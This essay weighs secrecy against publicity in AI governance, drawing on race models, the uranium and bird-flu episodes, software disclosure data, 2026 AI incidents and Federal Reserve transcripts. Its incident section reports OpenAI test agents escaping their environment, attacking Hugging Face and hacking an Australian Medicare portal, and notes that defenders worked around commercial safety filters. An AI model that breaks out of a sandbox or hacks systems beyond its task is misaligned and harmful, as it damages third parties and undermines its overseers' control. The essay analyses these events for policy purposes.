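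In this model, publishing both states' capabilities makes them compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but makes both cut safety to get ahead if they turn out to be close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information. In the example they plot, with fairly high enmity of 0.9, private information becomes safer above a decisiveness of 6. This is because closely matched states that can see each other's capabilities are very sensitive to luck. They stop sacrificing safety once a small sacrifice no longer reliably wins the race, while states that know only their own capabilities adjust more slowly.

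Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest judging this by how confidently people predict progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of success and spent heavily. By that measure, the AI race in 2026 looks fairly decisive, since the leading companies talk with some confidence about how soon they will automate their own research. That favours more caution about publishing who is ahead, but it has no bearing on whether to publish the danger itself.

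Emery-Xu and his co-authors sort four historical races by how large the gap was and whether the rivals could see it:

- *Large gap, hidden.* In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.
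- *Large gap, visible.* Most states that could build nuclear weapons have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since they can see that they would lose a race.
- *Small gap, visible.* After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme new priority, and the first American satellite flew about four months later.
- *Small gap, hidden.* South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its neighbours didn't start a race.

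These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it, because Emery-Xu and his co-authors chose them to fit the four boxes. The missile case is still a useful warning about secrecy. American officials raced against an arsenal that didn't exist, and accurate public figures would have calmed them.

The prediction that a side will give up once it sees it is far behind may be too optimistic about people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe actions. Unsafe actions brought a larger immediate reward and moved a player forward faster, but they raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Players who fell behind behaved less safely. This gives some reason to doubt that telling a side how far behind it is will make it slow down, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the setback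 hit only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hit everyone.

### Companies that want to slow down need to see each other

In both models, the race ends when somebody wins. But real companies keep watching and responding to each other, which can reverse the effect of information.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed *g*, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Once the more advanced company passes the threshold, both face a growing risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. They can *race* at full speed or *pace* themselves along the threshold. Each would be willing to pace if it trusted the other to do the same, and the threat of a race deters cheating.

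The threat works only if somebody notices the cheating. Suppose outsiders see a company's internal progress only after a delay *L*, and safety advances at a fraction *g* of top speed. A company that secretly speeds up then gains a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. If *g* is one half and the delay is six months, the company gains three months' worth of full-speed progress and keeps that lead.

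What the delay does depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is low, the companies race however much they can see.
- If it is intermediate, they can pace themselves only if the delay is below some critical length.
- If it is high enough, the risk alone deters them, and they can pace themselves at any delay.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can gain by committing to reveal internal progress early, perhaps through an outside evaluator embedded in the company. The result is theoretical and assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. Still, it raises a serious problem for systems in which only the regulator learns of companies' progress. If two companies report to an office that can't tell either of them about the other, each still has to worry that the other is cheating. The office could fix this without publishing everything, for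 instance by certifying that both were keeping to an agreed pace.

Companies could inform outsiders about their internal models without revealing very sensitive facts or explaining how to reproduce the models' capabilities. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that companies report how their internal models perform on key benchmarks and how those models relate to the public ones. Reporting shifts of staff and computing power towards internal use would also show outsiders how fast a company is automating its research.

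Secrecy and racing also reinforce each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. A historical correlation between secrecy and competition would therefore be weak evidence about which caused which.

### Uranium, and a silence that gave something away

Officials often talk as if keeping something secret from the public also keeps it secret from rivals. In 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium atoms can split, physicists tried to keep a secret from their rivals. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, saw that if each split released enough neutrons to cause more splits, the result might be a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris. By his own account in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard proposed that British, French and American physicists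 discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if neutrons were released.

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* traces the attempt through letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard with "Nuts!" but later agreed to abide by a majority vote. The French waited some weeks for a promised cable, heard nothing, and published in *Nature* that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi then thought there was no secret left. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published *how many* neutrons each split released, and a chain reaction depended on that number. They were arguing about whether secrecy is still needed once people know that something is possible but not how well it works.

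Szilard's friends proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to get credit for being first, but that the journals hold the papers back. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, leading American and British physicists agreed, but Joliot refused.

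Weart gives several reasons for the refusal. Joliot believed in open science. He and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and if somebody else published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries could be kept from the Germans and Soviets. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, from a US government history, says that self-censorship "largely collapsed" after the refusal. Physicists took more than another year to impose it fairly completely.

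Voluntary secrecy thus works only if everyone involved agrees to it, and AI companies have much the same worries about credit and money as the French had. The later secrecy may have been more effective. Weart lists a spring 1940 finding that carbon could be used in a reactor among the discoveries that physicists did withhold. Germany's physicists rejected carbon and relied on scarce heavy water, and the unpublished American result might have corrected their mistake. So there is a decent historical case for withholding the technical details of how a capability is achieved.

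The blackout also gave away information. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical note. A company that always publishes its models' hacking scores and suddenly stops would give its rivals a similar clue.

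Soviet intelligence had reported the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb Geographies*, so it would be wrong to credit the Soviet bomb to Flerov's reading. These reports support Kokotajlo's point that a government can keep a secret from its own public without keeping it from a rival state.

South Africa's programme shows that some secrets can keep rivals from reacting, at least for a while. For AI, the effect of publishing a finding depends on how much a foreign government would learn beyond what it can already get from spies, departing employees and the product itself. It would probably learn a lot more from published training methods, but not much more from a report that a model can hack.

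### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams of virologists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in September, so it was publicly known to be possible before any official considered the matter.

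That December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that people could misuse, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused such experiments for about a year. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured eventual publication in full. At the end of March, the board reviewed revised papers and changed its mind, backing Kawaoka's unanimously and the main content of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

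The board had tried to separate the finding from the method, but some people needed the method for good reasons. Health officials who monitor bird flu wanted to know which mutations to look for, and no working system existed for giving the details only to them. An AI regulator that plans to publish a warning and withhold the method should build such a system first. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing, so the use of export law against Anthropic in 2026 had a scientific precedent of sorts.

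Nobody has publicly tied an outbreak or attack to the two papers. This is weak evidence that publication was safe, since few people could have done the work even with instructions, and a rare catastrophe may not have happened yet. The dispute is better evidence about how to decide what to publish. Scientists, journalists and governments were able to argue for months about releasing methods that most of them hadn't seen, because the board had announced what it wanted to withhold and why.

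### Attackers and defenders read the same notice

Software offers much better data, because flaws are numerous and people record the dates. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records of flaws from the CERT Coordination Center and the public SecurityFocus database to compare how quickly vendors issued patches before and after disclosure. At any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch once the flaw was public. People don't choose at random which flaws to disclose, so some of that difference may come from the flaws themselves, but the effect is large and easy to explain, since publicity embarrasses vendors and endangers their customers.

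Publicity helps attackers too. Bilge and Dumitraș (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

Both sides of the secrecy debate can cite these figures. Skilled attackers had about ten months in which victims didn't know what to fix, and then less skilled attackers joined in, so secrecy mostly held back the unskilled. The sample contains only flaws that someone had already exploited, so it can't show how often a secret flaw stays harmless.

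In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) bases an analysis of AI release on this difference between skilled and unskilled attackers. Withholding an AI model delays only people who can't get an equivalent another way. A foreign intelligence agency can steal the model, copy it by distillation or use a rival's, but a small hospital's security team usually can't. If skilled attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding gives the attackers an advantage.

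In Commey's baseline, skilled attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one. These figures are assumptions chosen to explore the model. Commey adds that release may still be the worse choice, because opportunistic attackers, who have almost no access to substitutes, would immediately gain nearly the full ability, and nobody can recall a downloaded model.

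The same model shows how much a head start for defenders is worth. It works only if they finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of *d* per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of *a* per year, and the window lasts *T* years, the chance of success is

*d*/(*d* + *a*) × (1 − exp(−(*d* + *a*)*T*)).

If defenders need three months on average (*d* = 4) and attackers follow the baseline (*a* = 0.95), a six-month window succeeds 74% of the time and one that never closes succeeds 81%. Officials therefore gain very little by extending secrecy for years. Faster repairs would help more, and that usually means telling more of the people who can make them.

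Commey writes about the release of whole models, and an announcement reveals much less. Attackers can also learn where to look from a notice of a software flaw, whereas news that a company's model is good at finding flaws doesn't reveal where they are. The 100,000-fold rise is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the announcement alone.

### Mythos, Astra and the models anyone can download

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld the model from the public. The company revealed that the model could hack, roughly how well it could do so, and that Anthropic was ahead. It did not publish how to build such a model.

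Anthropic's rivals were close behind. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber the same month, and by June the security specialists who opposed the order against Anthropic no longer considered Mythos-class models unique.

Two months is very little time to hear of a rival's success, train a large model and release it. OpenAI and others must have done most of the work on their own models before Anthropic's announcement. The announcement may have changed what they did slightly, for example by leading them to advertise hacking skills or spend more on them, but they can hardly have learned from it that such a model was possible.

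The benefits of the announcement are easier to trace. Congressional staff got briefings within weeks, the Treasury secretary took up the threat to banks, and selected organisations began using the model to repair their own systems. The repairs didn't need publicity, and the briefings might have happened in private, but legislators are more likely to ask for a briefing about something they have read about in the news.

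On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach *Critical*, the top level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Rivals could learn more from using the model for an afternoon than from its rating, and customers were about to get access anyway. Such warnings also advertise the model, which gives companies a reason to issue them when it is nearly ready to sell. The capabilities that companies don't disclose are likely to be the ones they use in-house.

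Proliferation depends more on models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best of these trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The gap hadn't closed by late September 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, against 46 for Xiaomi's downloadable MiMo-V2.6-Pro, by Xiaomi's account. Index points don't convert neatly into months, and neither figure measures hacking specifically.

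If attackers could get an equivalent model within three months on average, the six-month head start in the earlier example would succeed only 49% of the time. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that society's defences depend on the time between a company telling the government about a capability and malicious people getting it. On these figures, a government that spent the first two months deciding whom to tell could use up most of that time.

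None of this shows whether publishing a capability helps rivals catch up. Downloadable models catch up with both announced and unannounced abilities, and their developers also benefit from published research, better chips and distillation from the products themselves. Isolating the effect of announcements would require comparing announced capabilities with similar ones that companies kept secret, and outsiders don't know what those are. The offices that receive confidential reports know, or soon will. California's emergency office could record when a company first reported each internal capability, whether the company announced it, and when a rival's public model matched it. A few years of records would show whether rivals catch up faster with announced capabilities than with secret ones, and the office could publish the comparison without naming any company.

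## How much time an AI crisis would leave for debate

Officials who want to act without the legislature usually say there is no time to consult it. Whether they are right depends on the speed of both the danger and the legislature. Good records show how fast two break-ins by OpenAI's AI agents developed in the summer of 2026, and a few laws that passed within days give some idea of how fast a legislature can act.

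### Twelve days at Hugging Face

*Agents* are AI models that take actions on computers by themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of them when they got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the platform for AI models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives these dates:

- *8 July.* The main part of the attack begins.
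- *11–13 July.* The attack peaks.
- *16 July.* Hugging Face discloses it.
- *17 July.* OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data.
- *19 July.* A monitoring tool inside OpenAI raises an alert.
- *20 July.* OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible.
- *21 July.* OpenAI says so in public.
- *26 August.* OpenAI publishes its report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research publish theirs.

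The agents moved much faster than the people did. One of them worked out how to make Hugging Face's server hand over unrelated files, and within hours hundreds of others were using the trick. Hugging Face's staff had to use AI to keep up. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they ran AI models over a log of more than 17,000 events and did in hours what would usually take days. (The safety filters on the commercial models they tried first blocked the work, because the filters couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to a downloadable model.)

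OpenAI took twelve days from the start of the main attack to discover its own part in it, and one more day to tell the public. Nobody deliberated about OpenAI's agents during those twelve days because nobody had connected them with the attack. OpenAI could have had longer, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments.

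### Ninety-seven days in Australia

Nearly three weeks before the main attack on Hugging Face began, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

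| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | At least 29 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 5 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 4 |
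| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 5 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it had started reviewing its agents' past behaviour after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It then waited about a month to tell anyone in Australia, and emailed an inbox meant for public tip-offs. Agency staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, and a weekend passed before they started to check it.

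After the flaw was confirmed, the agency's executives discussed what taking the portal offline would disrupt, and it was offline by 6 p.m. that same day. Officials spent most of the next nine days on briefings, log checks and worry about publicity. The agency's head of information security told the minister's office he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Because the portal was already offline, keeping quiet did little to speed up the response. However, officials had rated the breach as low in impact because they had no evidence that the agent had reached personal records. They would presumably have moved faster on a more serious breach.

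OpenAI told the government nothing for the first 83 of the 97 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The company has since begun monitoring its models in real time during tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when an agent hacked another target in Australia around the end of September, OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government within 48 hours. Cutting the delay from 83 days to two saves far more time than skipping a parliamentary debate could.

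Both cases were accidents that the company failed to notice. When a company finds a dangerous capability in a planned test, it knows at once, and officials may then move fast, as they did in the about 24 hours before the June order against Anthropic. In such cases, a legislature could be the slowest part of the process.

### How fast legislatures have moved

On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, the White House gave congressional leaders a draft resolution authorising military force. On 14 September, the Senate passed a version of it by 98 votes to 0 and the House by 420 to 1, and President George W. Bush signed it on 18 September. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007) describes how party leaders negotiated the text and bypassed the committees, which produced no reports on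 it. The House also rejected a motion to make the president report on his actions every 60 days.

Congress still made one important change. The draft would have let the president use force to "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression", with no limit on time or target. Leading members objected, and the final text covered only those behind the September attacks and anyone who had helped or harboured them. Even this proved looser than some members thought, as the president and his lawyers later cited it as authority for electronic surveillance without the usual approval from a special court. Tom Daschle, who led the Senate at the time, wrote in 2005 that minutes before the vote he had refused a White House request to let the president use force within the United States as well. The request doesn't appear in the official record, one of the drawbacks of negotiating a law in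 private over two days.

The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 was much longer, at 347 pages by New Law Journal's count. Ministers introduced the bill on Thursday 19 March, the House of Commons took it through every stage the following Monday, and it became law on 25 March. In *Coronavirus Bill* (2020), the House of Lords Constitution Committee accepted that the pandemic justified the hurry, but warned that fast-tracking limits members' chances to propose amendments, restricts what the public and affected groups can contribute, and can lead to poor law. The committee added that the ministers' broad powers would not have been acceptable in other circumstances. *Covid-19 and its impact on the constitutional relationship between Government and Parliament* (Konstadinides and Marsons, 2020) describes extra power for the executive as "an inevitable feature of fast-track legislation". As with the American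 resolution, a few days of argument still had some effect. The bill granted the powers for two years, and the opposition parties got ministers to accept a Commons review every six months.

These laws show how fast a legislature can act when nearly everyone agrees. An order against a popular AI product would divide legislators much more, so the two weeks Congress took to pass the 2008 bank rescue law may be a better guide. But members of Congress could read about that crisis in the newspapers, and a legislature can't start work on a finding it hasn't heard of. Australia's parliament could question OpenAI on 6 October, twelve days after Albanese's announcement, but it could have held the same hearing in August if OpenAI had reported the breach when it recorded it. New law is taking longer, as Australian ministers planned to introduce an AI safety bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early in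 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

### How much AI improves during a debate

AI in general keeps improving while legislators debate. One common measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/4) over a debate of *t* months. That is about 8% over two weeks (0.46 months) and 68% over three months. If the best model could do a ten-hour task when the debate began, the best model at the end could do a task of about 10.8 hours after two weeks, or 16.8 hours after three months.

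The doubling time is in dispute. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the measured time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates by Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models reached that level in spring 2026, so nobody knows precisely how fast the time horizon is growing now.

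| Doubling time | Six days (the Coronavirus Act) | Two weeks | 83 days (OpenAI's delay in telling Australia) | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 5% | 12% | 91% | 104% |
| Four months | 3% | 8% | 60% | 68% |
| 196 days | 2% | 5% | 34% | 38% |

On any of these estimates, a debate as quick as the one on the Coronavirus Act would take up very little of the available time. A three-month debate would take up a good deal of it, but hardly more than OpenAI's silence did.

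It is easy to read too much into these percentages. Progress comes in jumps when companies finish new models, so any given fortnight may bring no change or a large one. An 8% longer task horizon also doesn't mean 8% more danger, because the danger depends on whether a model crosses some threshold, such as being able to get through a hospital's defences unaided. A finished model doesn't become more capable while legislators debate it, so they should worry more about who might use or steal it in the meantime.

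### If AI speeds up its own development

These figures assume that the doubling time stays the same. It might shrink if AI systems did more and more of the work of building their successors, which is called *recursive self-improvement*. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The first *n* doublings then take 20 × (1 − 0.8^*n*) months. After a year, the time horizon would grow by about 20% during a two-week debate and more than quadruple during a three-month debate.

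Taken literally, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 20 months, so something, perhaps a shortage of chips, would have to break the pattern before then. But a legislature could run into trouble long before that.

It was unclear in autumn 2026 whether anything like this had begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May. In September the company said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen by about 14 points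 a year since September 2024, and the latest models are roughly on that trend. So AI seems to have taken over a lot of work inside at least one company without any obvious jump in the overall pace of progress. That could be because the remaining human work limits the pace, which might then change suddenly once AI can do that work too.

An expected acceleration is at least as good a reason to hold the debate early, while two weeks is still 8% of the time available, as it is to leave decisions to a few officials. People who expect an acceleration sometimes draw the second conclusion. To hold the debate early, though, legislators would have to know that the acceleration was coming, and the best evidence would be inside the companies, in the sort of internal-use findings that California's law keeps from legislators.

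### Decisions that take hours, weeks and years

The speed argument is strongest for containing an incident. When an agent is copying files from a server, someone has to cut it off within hours, and no legislature can meet in that time. In both 2026 cases, technical staff and their managers did this on their own systems, and they needed neither a president nor a new law. A government may need legal authority to disconnect systems that belong to other people, such as a private hospital's, but a legislature can grant that authority in general terms long before anyone knows which systems it will apply to.

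The need for speed justifies skipping debate for the first few days of a halt order. If a model is already public and can help attackers, debating for a week before ordering a halt could do serious harm. But once the model is offline, people can't misuse it, so much of the urgency is gone and officials have time to explain themselves. The June order lasted 18 days, about three times as long as the Coronavirus Act took to pass. Congress might well have failed to agree on anything in that time, but officials could at least have asked it, and after the first week lack of time was hardly an excuse for not doing so. Halting a model that is still in training may be less urgent from the start, unless the company is about to start using it or thieves are close to getting it.

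A state AI project takes months or years, since it needs buildings, electricity, staff and a lot of money. Legislators could debate it for three months while planners looked for a site. Its supporters would reply that a rival state won't wait, and that the frontier could move by 68% in those three months. This is a fair worry if the chips and staff are ready and only the vote is missing, but otherwise the debate delays the project by much less than three months. Their case would be stronger if AI progress were already accelerating. Even then, the urgent part might be much smaller than the whole project, such as guarding a model's weights against theft, and officials could do that immediately while the legislature debated the rest.

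## Do small groups deciding in private decide better or worse?

Even when a crisis leaves officials a few days to think, they may think better in private. Meade and Stasavage, an economist and a political scientist, cite James Madison's view that publicity would have made members of the 1787 convention that wrote the US Constitution reluctant to say what they really thought. Critics of secrecy, however, predict that a closed group will miss errors an outsider would have caught.

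Deciding in private could help a small group by making its members more willing to speak up, and hurt it by keeping out other reviewers. Suppose a plan to halt a model contains a flaw, and each reviewer has a one in five chance of spotting it and saying so. Five officials meeting in private will catch it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). If publicity makes each of them half as likely to speak up, they will catch it only 41% of the time. But if publicity also brings in 15 equally reluctant outside reviewers, the 20 will catch it 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers share blind spots, so extra ones help less than this. People use "transparency" to mean both exposing the officials already involved and letting more people in, but the two have opposite effects in this example.

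### The tapes that the Federal Reserve kept

The best measured evidence is about what happens when private discussions are made public. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, consists of seven governors and the presidents of 12 regional banks. All 19 speak at its meetings, but only 12 vote at any one time. Staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish new ones, each after five years. Greenspan had warned that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

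Researchers could therefore compare what officials said when they thought nobody would read it with what they said when they knew somebody would.

In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) coded the views that committee members expressed between 1989 and 1997. According to her corrected figures, voting members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's interest rate proposal 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Some members objected during the meeting and then voted yes, so anyone who read only the votes would have underestimated the disagreement.

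In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and Stasavage used these data to test Greenspan's warning. They found that members were less likely to voice disagreement with him after 1993, even allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. As a check, they ran the same test on the votes and found that the news about the transcripts had no effect on them, as expected, because the Fed had published votes all along.

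*How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) gives the raw counts for voting members at 32 meetings before the change and 32 after.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Views stated | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreements voiced by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Disagreements voiced by regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Members who disagreed aloud, then voted yes | 27 | 16 |
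| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |

Voiced disagreement fell from about 15% of stated views to 8%. But dissenting votes, which were public throughout, fell even more steeply. Meade and Stasavage's test suggests that the transcripts didn't cause the fall in dissenting votes. Something else must have made the committee more agreeable in those years, and it may also explain part of the fall in voiced disagreement.

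Swank and his co-authors think some of the argument moved elsewhere. If competent experts tend to reach the same conclusion, disagreement makes a committee look incompetent, so members who care about their reputations will want to settle their differences before a meeting that outsiders can read about. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that the governors had a much truer exchange of ideas at their own meeting the day before. Voiced disagreement fell by 71% among the governors and by 29% among the regional presidents, who didn't attend that meeting. This fits the theory, but there is no comparable record of what the governors said to each other ahead of meetings, either before or after 1993. Officials who had to publish the transcript of an AI emergency meeting could likewise make the decision by telephone the night before.

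Swank and colleagues also describe how *privacy* can distort a decision. Suppose a halt order requires every official on a panel to agree, and the public will learn what the panel decided but not what anyone said. If the panel doesn't issue the order, people may suspect that the officials disagreed. Officials who want to look competent then have a reason to issue it even if some of them have doubts.

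### More preparation, less conversation

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to sort the words in the transcripts into topics. Their main comparison covers the four years on either side of the change and the 19 members serving at the time. They separated the first part of each meeting, in which members describe the state of the economy after weeks of preparation, from the second, in which they respond to the chairman's proposal.

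After 1993, the average member used 30% more words in the policy discussion but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. In other words, members gave longer speeches and had less of a conversation. (The Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interjections.)

Many other things changed in the 1990s, so Hansen and his co-authors also compared newer members with veterans, on the theory that newer members have more reputation to win or lose. Relative to a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, a newer member changed as follows, measured against the average before the change:

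- used 48% more numbers when describing the economy, and covered a wider range of topics;
- made 34% fewer statements about policy and asked 52% fewer questions;
- became 3.5% more likely to go along with Greenspan, judging by the topics the member discussed.

Hansen and his co-authors interpret the first change as better preparation and the other two as conformity. They also found that newer members became more influential, as measured by how well the topics they raised predicted what Greenspan and others talked about later. From this they infer that the committee gained at least as much from preparation as it lost through conformity, but they don't claim that its interest rate decisions improved.

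The evidence of conformity is a little weak. On their measure, the average member was no less likely to dissent after 1993, and when they used Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded measure instead, the difference between newer and veteran members wasn't statistically significant. The evidence of preparation has a weakness too. When they reran the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, the estimated rise in newer members' use of numbers was about as large as the real one, although too imprecise to be statistically significant. The evidence for a loss of back-and-forth seems stronger, since the loss appears both on average and among newer members, and Meyer heard from others that meetings had been more spontaneous before the transcripts came out.

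### Whether the decisions were any better

Less dissent is bad only if the lost dissent was useful. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) tries to measure how often members were right, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008.

In their model, the economy is either in a boom, which calls for tight money, or in a recession, which calls for loose money. A member loses π by recommending tight money in a recession and 1 − π by recommending loose money in a boom. Leaving reputation aside, a member recommends tight money only if the probability of a boom seems higher than π. An unbiased member has a π of 0.5, while a member with a π of 0.7 is biased towards loose money and needs to be 70% sure of a boom before recommending tight money. Members also want outsiders to think they are experts, and an expert would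 make the right recommendation regardless of bias. When outsiders can read each recommendation, a biased member therefore has a reason to act more like an unbiased one.

Iaryczower and colleagues confirm that governors disagreed with the chairman about ten percentage points less often once they knew about the transcripts. But they estimate that publicity made correct recommendations more likely overall, with gains in recessions outweighing losses in booms. On this account, some of the lost dissent had reflected bias that members no longer wanted to display. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* gives a less favorable view of the trade-off, in which publicity can curb biased members but also lose some information.

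This is a working paper, and its model has to infer what the correct interest rate was in 1985 because nobody can look it up. Still, the paper is the most direct attempt to measure how good the decisions were, and its findings don't favour secrecy.

The Fed studies are about a committee that published its votes, had 19 members with their own staffs, and made the same kind of decision eight times a year. Outsiders read the transcripts five years later, too late to correct anything. The studies can therefore help officials decide whether to keep a record of who said what, and when to release it, but they reveal almost nothing about the effects of hiding a finding or a decision.

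The Bank of England found a sensible compromise on transcripts. Its rate-setters debate freely on the first day of their meeting and read out prepared positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, after eight years, but not of the first. Officials deciding on a halt order could similarly talk in private, then each publish a signed statement of their reasons. Eight years would be far too long a delay for AI, but the statements could be published immediately unless they described the weakness itself.

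### The Bay of Pigs, the missile crisis and Iraq

Crises are less tidy than interest rates, and the usual evidence about secret decisions in a crisis consists of famous stories.

In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained and armed by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them in three days. President John F. Kennedy had approved the plan after meetings with its CIA planners, the military chiefs and a few senior officials. To protect the secret, the planners had kept out the CIA's own analysts and the State Department's intelligence experts. If the landing failed, the exiles were supposed to escape into the Escambray Mountains. But the planners had since moved the landing site to a place about 80 miles from the mountains, across swamp and jungle. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, later admitted that he and his colleagues hadn't fully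 taken this in, though any map would have shown it.

Privacy didn't make people frank either. Schlesinger opposed the invasion in memos to Kennedy but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for not speaking up. Senator William Fulbright, whom Kennedy had invited to one meeting, did speak against it. The secret wasn't well kept. Ten days before the landing, the *New York Times* reported preparations for an invasion in an article its editors had toned down. Kennedy reportedly told one of them later that printing more would have saved him from a colossal mistake.

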